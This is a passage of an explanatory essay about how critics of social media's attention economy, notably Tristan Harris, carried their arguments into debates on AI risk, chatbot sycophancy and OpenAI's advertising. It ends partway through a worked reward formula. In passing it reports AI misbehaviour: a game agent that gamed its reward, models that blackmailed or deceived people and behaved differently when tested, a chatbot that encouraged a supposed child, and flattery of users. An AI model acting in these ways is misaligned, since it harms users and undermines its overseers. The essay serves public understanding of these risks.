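# How critics of the social media attention economy reshaped debates about AI risk

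## What did critics of the attention economy say about social media?

The attention economy consists of markets in which companies earn money from the time and attention people give their products. Newspapers and broadcasters have long sold advertisers access to their audiences. Social media companies such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok do the same with billions of people, and they record nearly everything each person taps. As early as 1971, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is short of attention.

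During the 2010s, some former technology employees, psychologists and parents began to argue that social media companies harm the people whose attention they sell. From 2023, many of them made much the same argument about AI chatbots. They joined a debate about AI that already centered on whether people could keep control of very capable machines.

### From advertisements to the endless feed

A social media company usually gives its service away and charges advertisers to reach its users. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy write that the companies first grew by adding users, but by the middle of the 2010s needed to earn more from each one. Their approach depended on how they sold ads. YouTube and TikTok mostly charge by the view, so they want people to stay. Facebook and Twitter (now X) more often charge for an action, such as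 a click or a purchase, so they want people to be active. Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* hearing in October 2021 that Facebook's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada was $51.58 per user for a single quarter.

Either way, the company needs a number that its software can act on each time someone opens the app. That number is engagement, a measure of how much people use a product, such as time spent, messages sent or days returned. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains why companies settled on it. Executives may care about next year's revenue, or even about whether users are happy, but nobody can work out how showing one post to one person affects either. The company does learn at once, for every post, whether that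 person clicked or watched to the end, so it uses engagement as a stand-in for those goals.

The software that acts on this number is a recommender system, which chooses and ranks what each user sees in a feed. It first cuts an enormous stock of posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate it estimates how likely this user is to react, mainly from records of how similar users reacted to similar posts. Then it sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustment for variety, and the company slots in its ads. From 2018 Facebook used a score it called "meaningful social interactions", which in simplified form looked like this:

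score = closeness to the poster × (w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …)

In Facebook's formula, each P is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action, such as liking or resharing a post, and each w is a weight that Facebook's staff set by hand. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, according to Narayanan, who pieced the formula together from leaked documents and the company's public descriptions. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare, while another from an equally close friend has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare. The first scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.05 + (30 × 0.01) = 0.35, so the second ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the first. Facebook had said the change would bring friends and family back into the feed. In 2019 it realised that viral posts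 were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

Designers work towards the same numbers. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the reader nears the bottom, so the page has no natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes. Edelson and colleagues point out that this also lets the company measure exactly how long each person watches each video.

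Companies arguably tune their products to whichever kind of use makes them money, rather than simply pushing for more minutes. People spent less time on Facebook after the 2018 change, and YouTube lost views in 2012 when it began ranking by watch time instead of clicks. Facebook also found that sending more notifications raised use at first but lowered it over a year.

### The people who made the case

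Tristan Harris joined Google in 2011 when it bought his start-up. In February 2013 he sent a few colleagues a slide deck called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which tens of thousands of Google employees eventually saw. The deck, reproduced with a transcript in Paul Marsden's *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*, lists five human weaknesses that products exploit. People misjudge how long a quick look will take. Unpredictable rewards hook them, which is why Harris compared refreshing an inbox to playing a slot machine. They fear missing something, they act on impulse when nothing slows them down, and stress makes all of this worse. Harris added that successful products win by exploiting these weaknesses, so a company that stops will lose ground to those that carry on.

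In 2013 Harris still thought Google could lead the industry away from competing for attention, because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. By June 2019 he had given up on that and moved from advising designers to political campaigning. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had tried and failed to change Google from the inside, because companies lack the right incentive, and that they had only ever changed under outside pressure.

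The campaign already had an organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Harris founded in 2018 with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, the designer who invented infinite scroll. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice for the 2019 hearing, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), described it as an inquiry into how algorithms might influence the public. At the hearing, Harris described an escalating "race to the bottom of the brain stem", a phrase he had already used on PBS. He said that companies began with slot-machine tricks, then added follower counts and likes, which got people hooked on attention from one another, and then competed on whose algorithm could best predict what would keep a person watching. He called the combined result, from short attention spans to political polarisation, "human downgrading". In *Testimony of Maggie Stanphill* (2019), Google's witness presented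 the company's work on users' "digital wellbeing". Marsden traces that work, including a dashboard in the 2018 version of Android, back to Harris's deck.

Most people encountered the argument through *The Social Dilemma*, a film that Jeff Orlowski directed and Netflix released in September 2020. It mixes a drama about a family with interviews with former technology employees. In the drama, one actor plays three algorithms as men in a control room, working out how to get a teenage boy back to his phone. Some 38 million households watched the film in its first four weeks. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* puts the total audience at more than 100 million by 2025, and notes that Facebook felt obliged to publish a reply. The Center helped make the film and is not a neutral judge of its influence, but no other statement of the critique before 2023 reached as many people.

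The campaigners had lacked evidence from inside a company until Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, supplied it. *Frances Haugen says Facebook's algorithms are dangerous. Here's why* (Hao, 2021) recounts how she collected internal reports and research from the company's staff network before she quit in May 2021. These became the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Facebook Files". According to Michigan Public (2021), they showed that Facebook knew Instagram had a negative effect on some teenagers. Haugen told senators that engagement-based ranking was dangerous, and that saying so meant "basically damning 10 years of my own work".

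Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, focused on children. In *The Social Dilemma* he noted that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls had risen since about 2009, by 62% among those aged 15 to 19 and 189% among those aged 10 to 14. He blamed social media, though other researchers dispute how much of the rise it explains. Parents gave the cause its moral weight, and the Center says the film helped to mobilise Parents for Safe Online Spaces, a group of families who lost children to harms they trace to the internet. Longer-established children's organisations made a similar case, including Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families, and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children.

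### Incentive, design, harm

The critics' shared reasoning, the engagement argument, is that technology harms people because companies profit from maximising use. The Center for Humane Technology's *The CHT Perspective* uses a maxim from the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome." Harris had said in Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017) that people can learn a company's true goals by looking at what it is beholden to.

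Critics argued that Instagram's harms could be predicted from its owner's incentives. The company earns more when people react more, so it will rank posts by expected reaction. A girl who looks up healthy recipes will then see whatever holds the attention of girls like her, and some of that will promote anorexia. Haugen testified that Facebook's staff had recreated this path and confirmed that it happens. Nobody has to intend the result, and she did not think Facebook ever set out to build something destructive. She said that the growth and safety staff worked separately, and that new growth projects regularly undid safety measures.

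The link from incentive to design is well supported, more so than the link from design to harm. Narayanan reports that around the start of 2021, Facebook trained software to spot posts that users considered "bad for the world" and pushed those posts down the feed. It worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company put in a weaker version. The link from design to harm needs its own evidence, because knowing a company's incentives doesn't show how much damage its feed does, or to whom.

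Critics blamed companies and their designs more than users. Harris thought appeals to self-control were close to a trick when, as he put it, a thousand engineers sit on the other side of the screen. He compared platforms to therapists, lawyers and priests, who know their clients' secrets, and wanted the law to give platforms a fiduciary duty to act in their users' interest. Haugen likewise told a House subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), that the problem was "not simply a matter of some social media users being angry or unstable".

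Haugen thought removing individual posts was equally hopeless. Facebook promised that AI would catch the dangerous material its ranking promoted, but according to its own research, AI could not do so adequately. Removing posts also involves governments in deciding which opinions people may express. Changing the ranking involves them less directly, if at all, because a chronological feed treats every opinion alike. There was also a legal reason to focus on ranking, since Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Haugen wanted Congress to lift that protection for ranking decisions, arguing that platforms have "100 percent control over their algorithms", as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing*. Lawyers who targeted design instead of content later won verdicts against Meta, Facebook's parent company,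 and YouTube.

Narayanan, who also criticizes engagement ranking, thinks parts of this picture are wrong. Harris told senators that watching YouTube was like playing chess against Garry Kasparov, but people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Recommender systems are good at predicting what will please a crowd but rather poor at predicting what one person will like. Narayanan also holds that a feed's effects come from users and algorithms together, and that engineers have very little control over them. This is compatible with Haugen's claim, since Facebook's staff chose the weight on reshares but did not foresee what it would do. The company is still responsible for that choice, but the talk of mind control is harder to defend.

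### Language models, sycophancy and misalignment

Harris had been calling recommender systems AI for years. He told a conference that addiction to apps was "basically AI pointed at our brains", according to Nusca's *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products* (2018). In Stanford eCorner's *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), he moved between future scenarios of runaway AI and the AI already extracting people's attention. Chatbots, though, are a different kind of software from feeds, and people discuss them in different terms.

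A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it rates "Paris" as very likely. It adds that word and predicts again, repeating this to write a whole answer. ChatGPT and its rivals are language models that people use by talking to them.

A model that has only been through this process makes a poor assistant. If asked a question, it may reply with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers therefore use preference training, which adjusts the model to give more of the replies people rate highly. For example, raters might prefer an answer about removing a wine stain that gives clear steps to one that rambles. After many thousands of such comparisons, the model tends to give clear steps, including on subjects no rater saw.

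Raters also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. For example, a man describes his plan to put his savings into a restaurant on a street with no passers-by, and the chatbot calls it bold and inspiring. A sycophantic chatbot, like a social media feed, favours what pleases in the moment. But a rating does not measure time spent, and a model can become sycophantic even if no one is trying to keep its users online.

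Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that differ from those its developers intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. According to the misalignment argument, the main danger of AI is that far more capable systems could act on unintended goals, and that people could even lose control of them.

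Critics of social media use the word "misalignment" differently. Haugen spoke of "misalignment between Facebook decisions and the values" of most of its users, and the Center writes of "misaligned incentives". They mean that the company itself is misaligned, though its software may be doing exactly what the company wants. Facebook's 2018 formula was misaligned in both senses. The company chose to rank posts by engagement because engagement made money, and the formula promoted more outrage when its engineers had wanted more content from friends and family.

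## How did these critics come to campaign about AI?

By his own account, Tristan Harris was not following AI closely when people inside AI companies began calling him in January 2023. ChatGPT had been out for less than two months, and OpenAI was about to release a much more capable model, GPT-4. The callers told Harris and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, that the race between the companies was out of control and that somebody had to alert Washington and the public. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Harris recalled asking why the people who had worked on AI safety for years did not have this handled. In another interview that year, transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained that their policy papers were not leading to action. Harris and Raskin knew less about AI than those people, but *The Social Dilemma* had given them an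 audience.

They interviewed about 100 people in the field and built a talk, "The AI Dilemma", from what they heard. They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to journalists, national security officials and other contacts, and the recorded version dates from 9 March 2023. On its page *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology counts 3.6 million views of the talk and credits it with informing briefings to governors, spurring on safety teams inside the companies and bringing the idea of an "AI race" into mainstream conversation. Apart from the view count, which anyone can check, these claims are the Center's own estimate of its influence.

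### First contact and second contact

Harris and Raskin argued that humanity's "first contact" with AI was the recommender system, which they called curation AI because it chooses among things that people have made. In their view, a fairly simple program that only picked the next post had been enough to cause addiction, polarisation and a breakdown of democracy, though its engineers intended none of this. Harris said, in The Singju Post's transcript, that "humanity lost" in this first contact. "Second contact" was generative AI, or creation AI, which produces text, pictures and voices itself.

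Harris said that by the time people understood what social media feeds did, teenagers' social lives, journalism and elections all depended on them, which made them very hard to regulate. Chatbots were not yet so entangled with society, he argued, so people still had a short time to decide how companies should release them.

Harris and Raskin also expected chatbot companies to compete for closeness with users, much as social media companies had competed for attention in the "race to the bottom of the brain stem" that Harris described to senators in 2019. Raskin called the new competition a "race to intimacy" and predicted that whichever chatbot held the main intimate relationship in a person's life would win. Their example was Replika, a company that offers chatbots as friends.

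Meanwhile the companies were racing to deploy AI. Harris said ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Microsoft was putting its chatbot into the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had just given its users, many of them teenagers, a chatbot called My AI. When Raskin posed as a 13-year-old and told My AI about an adult who was planning a romantic trip with him, it replied encouragingly. Harris told the NBC presenter Lester Holt, in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences* (2023), that companies could not deploy AI that quickly "and also get it right".

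The Snapchat test is good evidence of haste but weaker evidence for the engagement argument, because a company can rush out an unsafe chatbot without designing it to hold anyone's attention. Harris came close to conceding this in the talk when he said that the new AI was not "optimizing for anything particularly" and that the danger lay in what it made possible, such as automated scams, cyberattacks and blackmail. Critics had traced the harm from feeds to what companies told their software to maximise, whereas most of the harms Harris now listed came from what anyone could do with the software.

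### Half the engineers

Harris told his audience that the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Raskin explained the phrase as the fear that such a system will improve itself and then grant a wish disastrously. In his example, a man asks to be the richest person alive, so the AI kills everyone else. Raskin called this a real concern, but one to discuss another day.

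Harris opened his talk by saying that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Later he gave a brief version of the misalignment argument, comparing preference training to clicker-training a dog and doubting that a clever model would keep behaving well when unsupervised. He spent only a few minutes on the race to intimacy, between a warning about machines that learn to out-argue any human and figures on how fast ChatGPT had spread.

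The plane analogy also opened "You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill", a *New York Times* essay that Harris and Raskin published that month with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Its readers therefore saw the extinction figure before anything about attention. Lohre reproduces the first lines in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. Harris and Raskin had already borrowed a comparison from Harari in their talk, that AI is to the world of language and symbols what nuclear weapons are to the physical world.

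Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, called the figure false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a small research group, which contacted attendees of two machine-learning conferences. About 17% of them, or 738 people, responded. By the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count, only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI, and 81 of those put the chance at 10% or more. Besides extinction, the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which people could survive.

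I make that exactly half of those who answered, so Harris did not invent the number.

AI Impacts asked only some of its survey respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, which partly explains the small sample. But Harris presented the answers of 81 people as the view of half the profession, and he left out disempowerment. His comparison with a plane made the claim more misleading, because aircraft engineers can work from tests and past flights, while these researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built.

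Weiss-Blatt's broader complaint was about "criti-hype", criticism that repeats the industry's boasts as warnings. Her example was Google's claim that a model had learned Bengali without training on it, when its training data did include Bengali. Harris and Raskin had instead described models that learned to answer questions in English and then, once they were large enough, could suddenly answer in Persian too. They mentioned that such models had been trained on text in many languages, so her correction doesn't refute them, though their line "No one knows why" made the result sound spookier than necessary.

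The charge of hype also depends on whether the boasts are true. Harris and Raskin said that AI was beating tests about as fast as researchers could write them, and that even professional forecasters had underestimated its progress. Both claims have held up well. By March 2026 Harris could point to models that had solved mathematical problems open for decades.

### Incentives, races and governments

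By February 2024, Harris thought AI could threaten the entire world, according to the notice for How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024). He made his case most neatly that May in *The Economist*. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, Harris (2024) argued that the incentives behind AI are as perverse as those behind social media, that companies are again racing each other, and that governments are again waiting too long. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

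The claim about incentives is the weakest. Harris repeated Charlie Munger's maxim about incentives and outcomes, but the incentive Harris named for AI was the pressure to be first to market. His examples of harm were cloned voices used to cheat the elderly, fake nude pictures of teenagers, and blackmail. None of these makes a company more money by keeping people on its product longer.

Harris and Raskin gave a better account in the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), where Raskin said it was a pet peeve of theirs when people reduced everything to profit. Harris described a cycle in which a company launches an impressive model and attracts millions of users, which persuades investors to put up money. The company spends the money on chips and engineers, and uses them, along with training data from users' conversations, to build the next model. Engagement still matters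 here, but to raise money and gather data instead of to sell advertisements. The cycle also explains why a company would give an expensive chatbot to children who cannot pay for it, since people tend to stay with the products they grew up with.

The cycle partly answers an early criticism. Carrigan, in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, found it "rather impressive" that the pair could discuss a race between companies without discussing the political economy of the technology sector, meaning roughly who owns the companies, who funds them and who gains. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions*, from May 2023, said that AI was arriving in "the misaligned system of late stage capitalism", which mentions the subject but explains little. The 2025 account at least includes the investors, so Carrigan's criticism was fair to the talk but applies less to what came later.

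The claim about races is stronger. Suppose two companies each have a chatbot that needs six more months of testing. Each gains by releasing now if its rival waits, and loses the market by waiting if its rival releases now. So both release, even if both would prefer that neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It fits both Harris's 2013 warning that a company that stops exploiting people's weaknesses will fall behind its rivals and Snapchat's hurry ten years later. The dilemma arises whether or not chatbots maximise engagement.

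Harris wanted liability to make unsafe releases expensive for companies. But he and Raskin later argued that AI companies believe the winner will dominate everyone else, and that they treat lawsuits and even teenagers' suicides as "collateral damage" compared with that prize. If that is right, ordinary damages will not slow them down much. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless the damages are enormous or governments also set rules that companies cannot avoid by paying.

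In the talk, Harris addressed the common objection that any country that slows down will lose to China. He argued that reckless deployment would itself weaken the United States, as he thought social media had done. Raskin added that Chinese developers were learning from models that American companies had released or leaked. They proposed slowing public releases while research continued.

Harris wrote that the world had taken a "wait-and-see approach" to social media, and that AI executives were now welcoming regulation in public while their lobbyists worked against it. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Weiss-Blatt objects that consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to AI, and quotes Lina Khan, writing for the Federal Trade Commission, making the same point. Weiss-Blatt is right, but Harris and Raskin had asked for a requirement that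 companies show a model is safe before they release it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must, and those laws mostly do not include one.

### From attention to attachment

In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a teenager in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense attachment to a Character.AI companion chatbot. "The AI Dilemma" had predicted a race to intimacy, and his death showed the harm it could do. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, had co-written an article about "addictive intelligence" months before he heard of the case. He said in the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One* that the danger was still hypothetical when he wrote the article.

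The engagement argument applied much better to companion chatbots than to voice scams. Daniel Barcay, the Center's executive director, told Pataranutaporn and his colleague Pattie Maes that companies had an incentive to keep people talking as long as possible, and that their methods included flattery and deception. The race for attention had become a race "for our affection and even our intimacy". Maes thought this could be more isolating than social media, which groups people who share a worldview, because a chatbot that always agrees can leave a person alone in a bubble.

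Barcay also worried that models learn to tell people what they want to hear without anyone intending it. In his account, a model that has learned to continue text will play along, as an improvising actor does, and become whoever the user seems to want. If he is right, a chatbot from a company with no interest in engagement could do the same, so the pursuit of engagement may not fully explain the behavior.

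In January 2026 the Center for Humane Technology gave the name "attachment economy" to business built on users' emotional bonds with chatbots. Zak Stein, a researcher who had studied people harmed by their relationships with chatbots, argued that social media companies had turned people's attention into something they could sell, and that chatbot companies were now doing the same to the capacity to bond with others. This went further than the earlier criticism of social media, because a person who feels that a chatbot loves them has a reason to stay even when it makes them miserable, while somebody bored with a feed can open another app. In the Center's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), Sasha Fegan described systems "literally programmed to exploit human attachment for profit".

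Her evidence didn't fully support that sentence. Stein had gone through dozens of cases, read the conversations and interviewed the people involved, some of whom had lost jobs or marriages or spent time in psychiatric hospitals. Cases like these show what the harm looks like, but not how common it is or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. Fegan seems to have known this, because she asked readers to send their own stories to a research project, saying academics needed more data. Such an appeal mostly reaches people who have had bad experiences.

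The idea still spread quickly. That same week, Harris and Barcay were in Davos for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, where one venue's programme included a panel called "Monetizing Attachment". Jonathan Haidt was among the speakers who joined them there. Although Carrigan criticised "The AI Dilemma", he had thought the talk valuable, particularly for treating intimacy as a turning point.

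The campaign about social media also continued. Raskin testified in New Mexico's child-safety trial against Meta, according to *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* from Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan.

### Arms races and rogue machines

Harris himself spent much of 2026 talking about other dangers. When Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, asked him to start with what AI was already doing to people's mental health, Harris talked about lost jobs, a few companies that could take in trillions of dollars, and governments that could watch everyone. He ended with systems that escape human control. He said models had already blackmailed and deceived people "in certain situations" and behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested.

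He still used social media to introduce his concerns about AI. He told Hagens that a feed was "a little baby AI", and that if a baby could do so much damage, people should worry about the adult. In a late 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called the software behind social media a "narrow misaligned AI that went rogue".

That phrase makes the two arguments sound closer than they are. Facebook could change its ranking formula whenever it chose. When staff lowered the weight on reshares, the software used the lower weight. Its results had surprised the engineers, which is a real similarity to misalignment, but people who fear rogue AI worry about a system that its owners cannot correct.

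By the autumn Harris was making the case to politically opposed audiences. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Harris appeared on FOX News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026), where the subjects included safety tests in which AI had gone rogue. In October, on the left-leaning Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he argued that the arms race will change once companies and countries fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to each other. This offers a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, since nobody gains from winning a race that destroys the winner. It only works if the competitors believe in the danger, which may be why he now spends so much time describing it.

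Both programmes introduced him as a voice in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and asked researchers, critics and executives what kind of world his child would inherit. Harris and Raskin are among the interviewees. Neither directed or produced the film, but Harris helped bring it about. According to Weiss-Blatt, the producers said on the Center's podcast that he approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that "The AI Dilemma" convinced them to make AI their next subject. She adds that the film gradually adopts his view and ends with his call to action and a code for viewers to scan.

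Harris hoped the film would do for AI what *The Social Dilemma* had done for social media. It earned about $1.3 million at the box office, a figure that excludes home viewing. In his most memorable line, he says he has friends who work on AI risk and think "their kids won't see high school". Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, took the warning seriously but thought Roher should have asked much more about class and wealth, and about who would get the digital doctors and tutors that optimists promise. Carrigan had made a similar complaint three years earlier. *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, a review in The Verge, made the other familiar complaint, that AI's promoters and detractors both tend to sound like "fantastical ad copy".

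Weiss-Blatt also objected to how the film handles blackmail. Roher asks whether anyone taught Anthropic's model to blackmail a fictional employee, and Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, replies that it learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that Anthropic's researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Ladish may still be right that nobody trained the model to blackmail people, and safety testers are supposed to look hard for failures, but viewers needed to know how hard they had looked. Harris's phrase "in certain situations" is slightly more careful. By October 2026, the worry no longer rested only on staged tests, as Democracy Now! also cited AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release.

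Weiss-Blatt disputes the film's portrayal of Harris as standing between people who expect doom and people who want to speed up AI development. She reports that the Center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about extinction. The grant makes it odd to present him as a neutral guide, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

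The Center for Humane Technology no longer treats the attention economy and AI risk as separate causes. Its page for viewers of the film *The AI Doc* sets out seven principles for AI. One is that companies must not design AI to mimic humans to capture attention or manufacture connection, and another is that governments must agree on international limits before anyone crosses them. The Center's listed allies include Fairplay and the Center for AI Safety.

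## Are chatbots built to maximise engagement, as feeds were?

In its rule against AI that mimics humans to capture attention, the Center for Humane Technology assumes that companies have a reason to build such AI. With feeds, critics could trace that reason from advertising through company targets and ranking software to design. Chatbot companies need not repeat every step. A company funded by advertising could still train its model only to be accurate, and a model could end up flattering people even if its maker sells no ads.

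### Who pays for a chatbot

Showing someone another post costs a social media company almost nothing and gives it another place to put an ad. A chatbot computes each reply from scratch, which is expensive. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Suppose each reply costs OpenAI one cent (an invented figure) and a subscriber pays $8 a month, the price of its ChatGPT Go plan in January 2026. Before any ad revenue, the company makes $7 from a subscriber who asks for 100 replies a month and loses $2 on one who asks for 1,000. With a flat fee, the most profitable customers are those who pay every month and rarely use the service. The company needs people to come back often enough that they don't cancel, but it gains nothing from use beyond that.

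Usage limits weaken this argument. In late November 2026, OpenAI corrected a billing mistake and told subscribers they would reach their limits 40% faster on its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* adds that heavy users may have to buy credits or a more expensive plan. Once people pay for extra messages, more use brings in more money. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models also pay by use, though they have good reason to control their spending.

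Advertising brings chatbots closest to the business model of social media feeds. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with US adults on the free and Go plans. The ads appear below an answer when a product is relevant to the conversation, such as hot sauce below a Mexican recipe. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's help page on ads. Each additional message is therefore another chance for OpenAI to earn money. When OpenAI announced the test, it said free users could turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

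These ads still look more like Google's search ads than Facebook's. Someone who asks which tent to buy is worth a lot to a tent company, even if they stay only briefly. For much the same reason, Tristan Harris hoped in 2013 that Google could stop competing for attention. OpenAI similarly tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals. That is a sales pitch, though, and many people also use ChatGPT to talk about personal matters such as their marriages.

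So far advertising is a small part of OpenAI's business. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the company's revenue at $50 billion a year, based on its autumn pace. Ads had reached a pace of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the pace was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes cautions in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) that the $3 billion figure may reflect a shopping spike.

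Ads therefore bring in roughly 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue, whereas Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from them, according to a column on Advisor Perspectives (2026). More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even the December pace comes to less than $3 per person a year. Facebook earned more than 17 times as much per user in a single quarter of 2021, though that was in its richest market. But OpenAI wants much more from ads. In April it expected them to bring in $2.5 billion during 2026, The Daily Upside reported, and at the rates it has since announced it will fall well short.

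### The promise about time

OpenAI set out its rules for advertising a few weeks before the test, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations, and it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The column on Advisor Perspectives described this last promise as the hardest to keep. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders can see whether an ad is labelled but not what the company's engineers are aiming for.

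Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the week ads appeared in ChatGPT. Her *New York Times* essay was headlined "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Hitzig did not object to advertising as such, but she argued in her essay, which DT Next reprinted, that ads based on what people had told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands. She said people had told it about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She expected OpenAI to keep its rules at first, but thought it was giving itself "strong incentives to override its own rules". She pointed to Facebook, whose early promises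 included letting users vote on policy changes, and which dropped those promises under pressure from advertising.

That is a reasonable forecast, but her evidence that the rules were already eroding is weaker. She cited reports that OpenAI optimises for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, and added that it "likely" does so by making the model more flattering. She did not say that she had seen this herself. Even if the reports are accurate, they would not contradict OpenAI's promise. The company has ruled out trying to keep people on ChatGPT for longer, but not trying to bring them back every day, which is also a form of engagement.

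Gizmodo pointed out that the promise is not binding, and that some experts consider flattery a deliberate way to hook users. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These results suggest that users tolerate the ads, but they do not show whether the company has changed what it trains ChatGPT to do.

Anthropic says it will never put ads in its chatbot, Claude. Hitzig did not think every company could do the same, because Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and the best subscriptions to the leading chatbots cost $200 to $250 a month. She suggested that businesses that replace workers with AI pay a surcharge to fund cheap access for everyone else. She also proposed an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations in advertising, or a cooperative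 that would hold users' data on their behalf. All of these measures would weaken the incentive to exploit people, but they would not directly change what developers reward in training, which shapes much of a chatbot's manner.

### The feed's formula and the chatbot's

Facebook's 2018 formula belonged to a family of ranking scores of roughly this form, in which staff set each weight w:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × expected watch time

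In the usual form of preference training, developers adjust a chatbot's model to make a different quantity as large as possible:

objective = expected reward − β × drift from the original model

The reward is a score for each reply, usually produced by a reward model, a second program trained on many human judgements to predict which replies people prefer. Drift measures how far the new model has moved from the original. To calculate it, developers divide the new model's probability of writing a given reply by the original's, take the logarithm, and average the result over the new model's replies. The number β sets how heavily they penalise drift. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce strange replies that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

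A feed's ranking formula and a chatbot's training reward both rely on predictions of what people will like or do, and in both cases staff decide what counts towards the score. OpenAI, for example, combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and the balance between them shapes how ChatGPT behaves. But a feed scores and selects other people's posts for each user as they scroll, while a chatbot's developers apply the reward during training, which changes the model before the public uses it. Staff can change a feed's weights at any time, but developers who change a reward have to train the model again.

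The formula for chatbots does not mention engagement, but a company can put it into the reward. Take the man who wants to put his savings into a badly placed restaurant. Reply A warns him about the location. It has a quality of 0.9, and there is a 0.3 chance that he writes back. Reply B calls the plan bold and asks what he will serve. Its quality is only 0.7, but there is a 0.8 chance that he continues. Let the reward be quality plus λ times the chance of continuing, where λ is the company's weight on engagement:

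reward for A = 0.9 + 0.3λ
reward for B = 0.7 + 0.8λ

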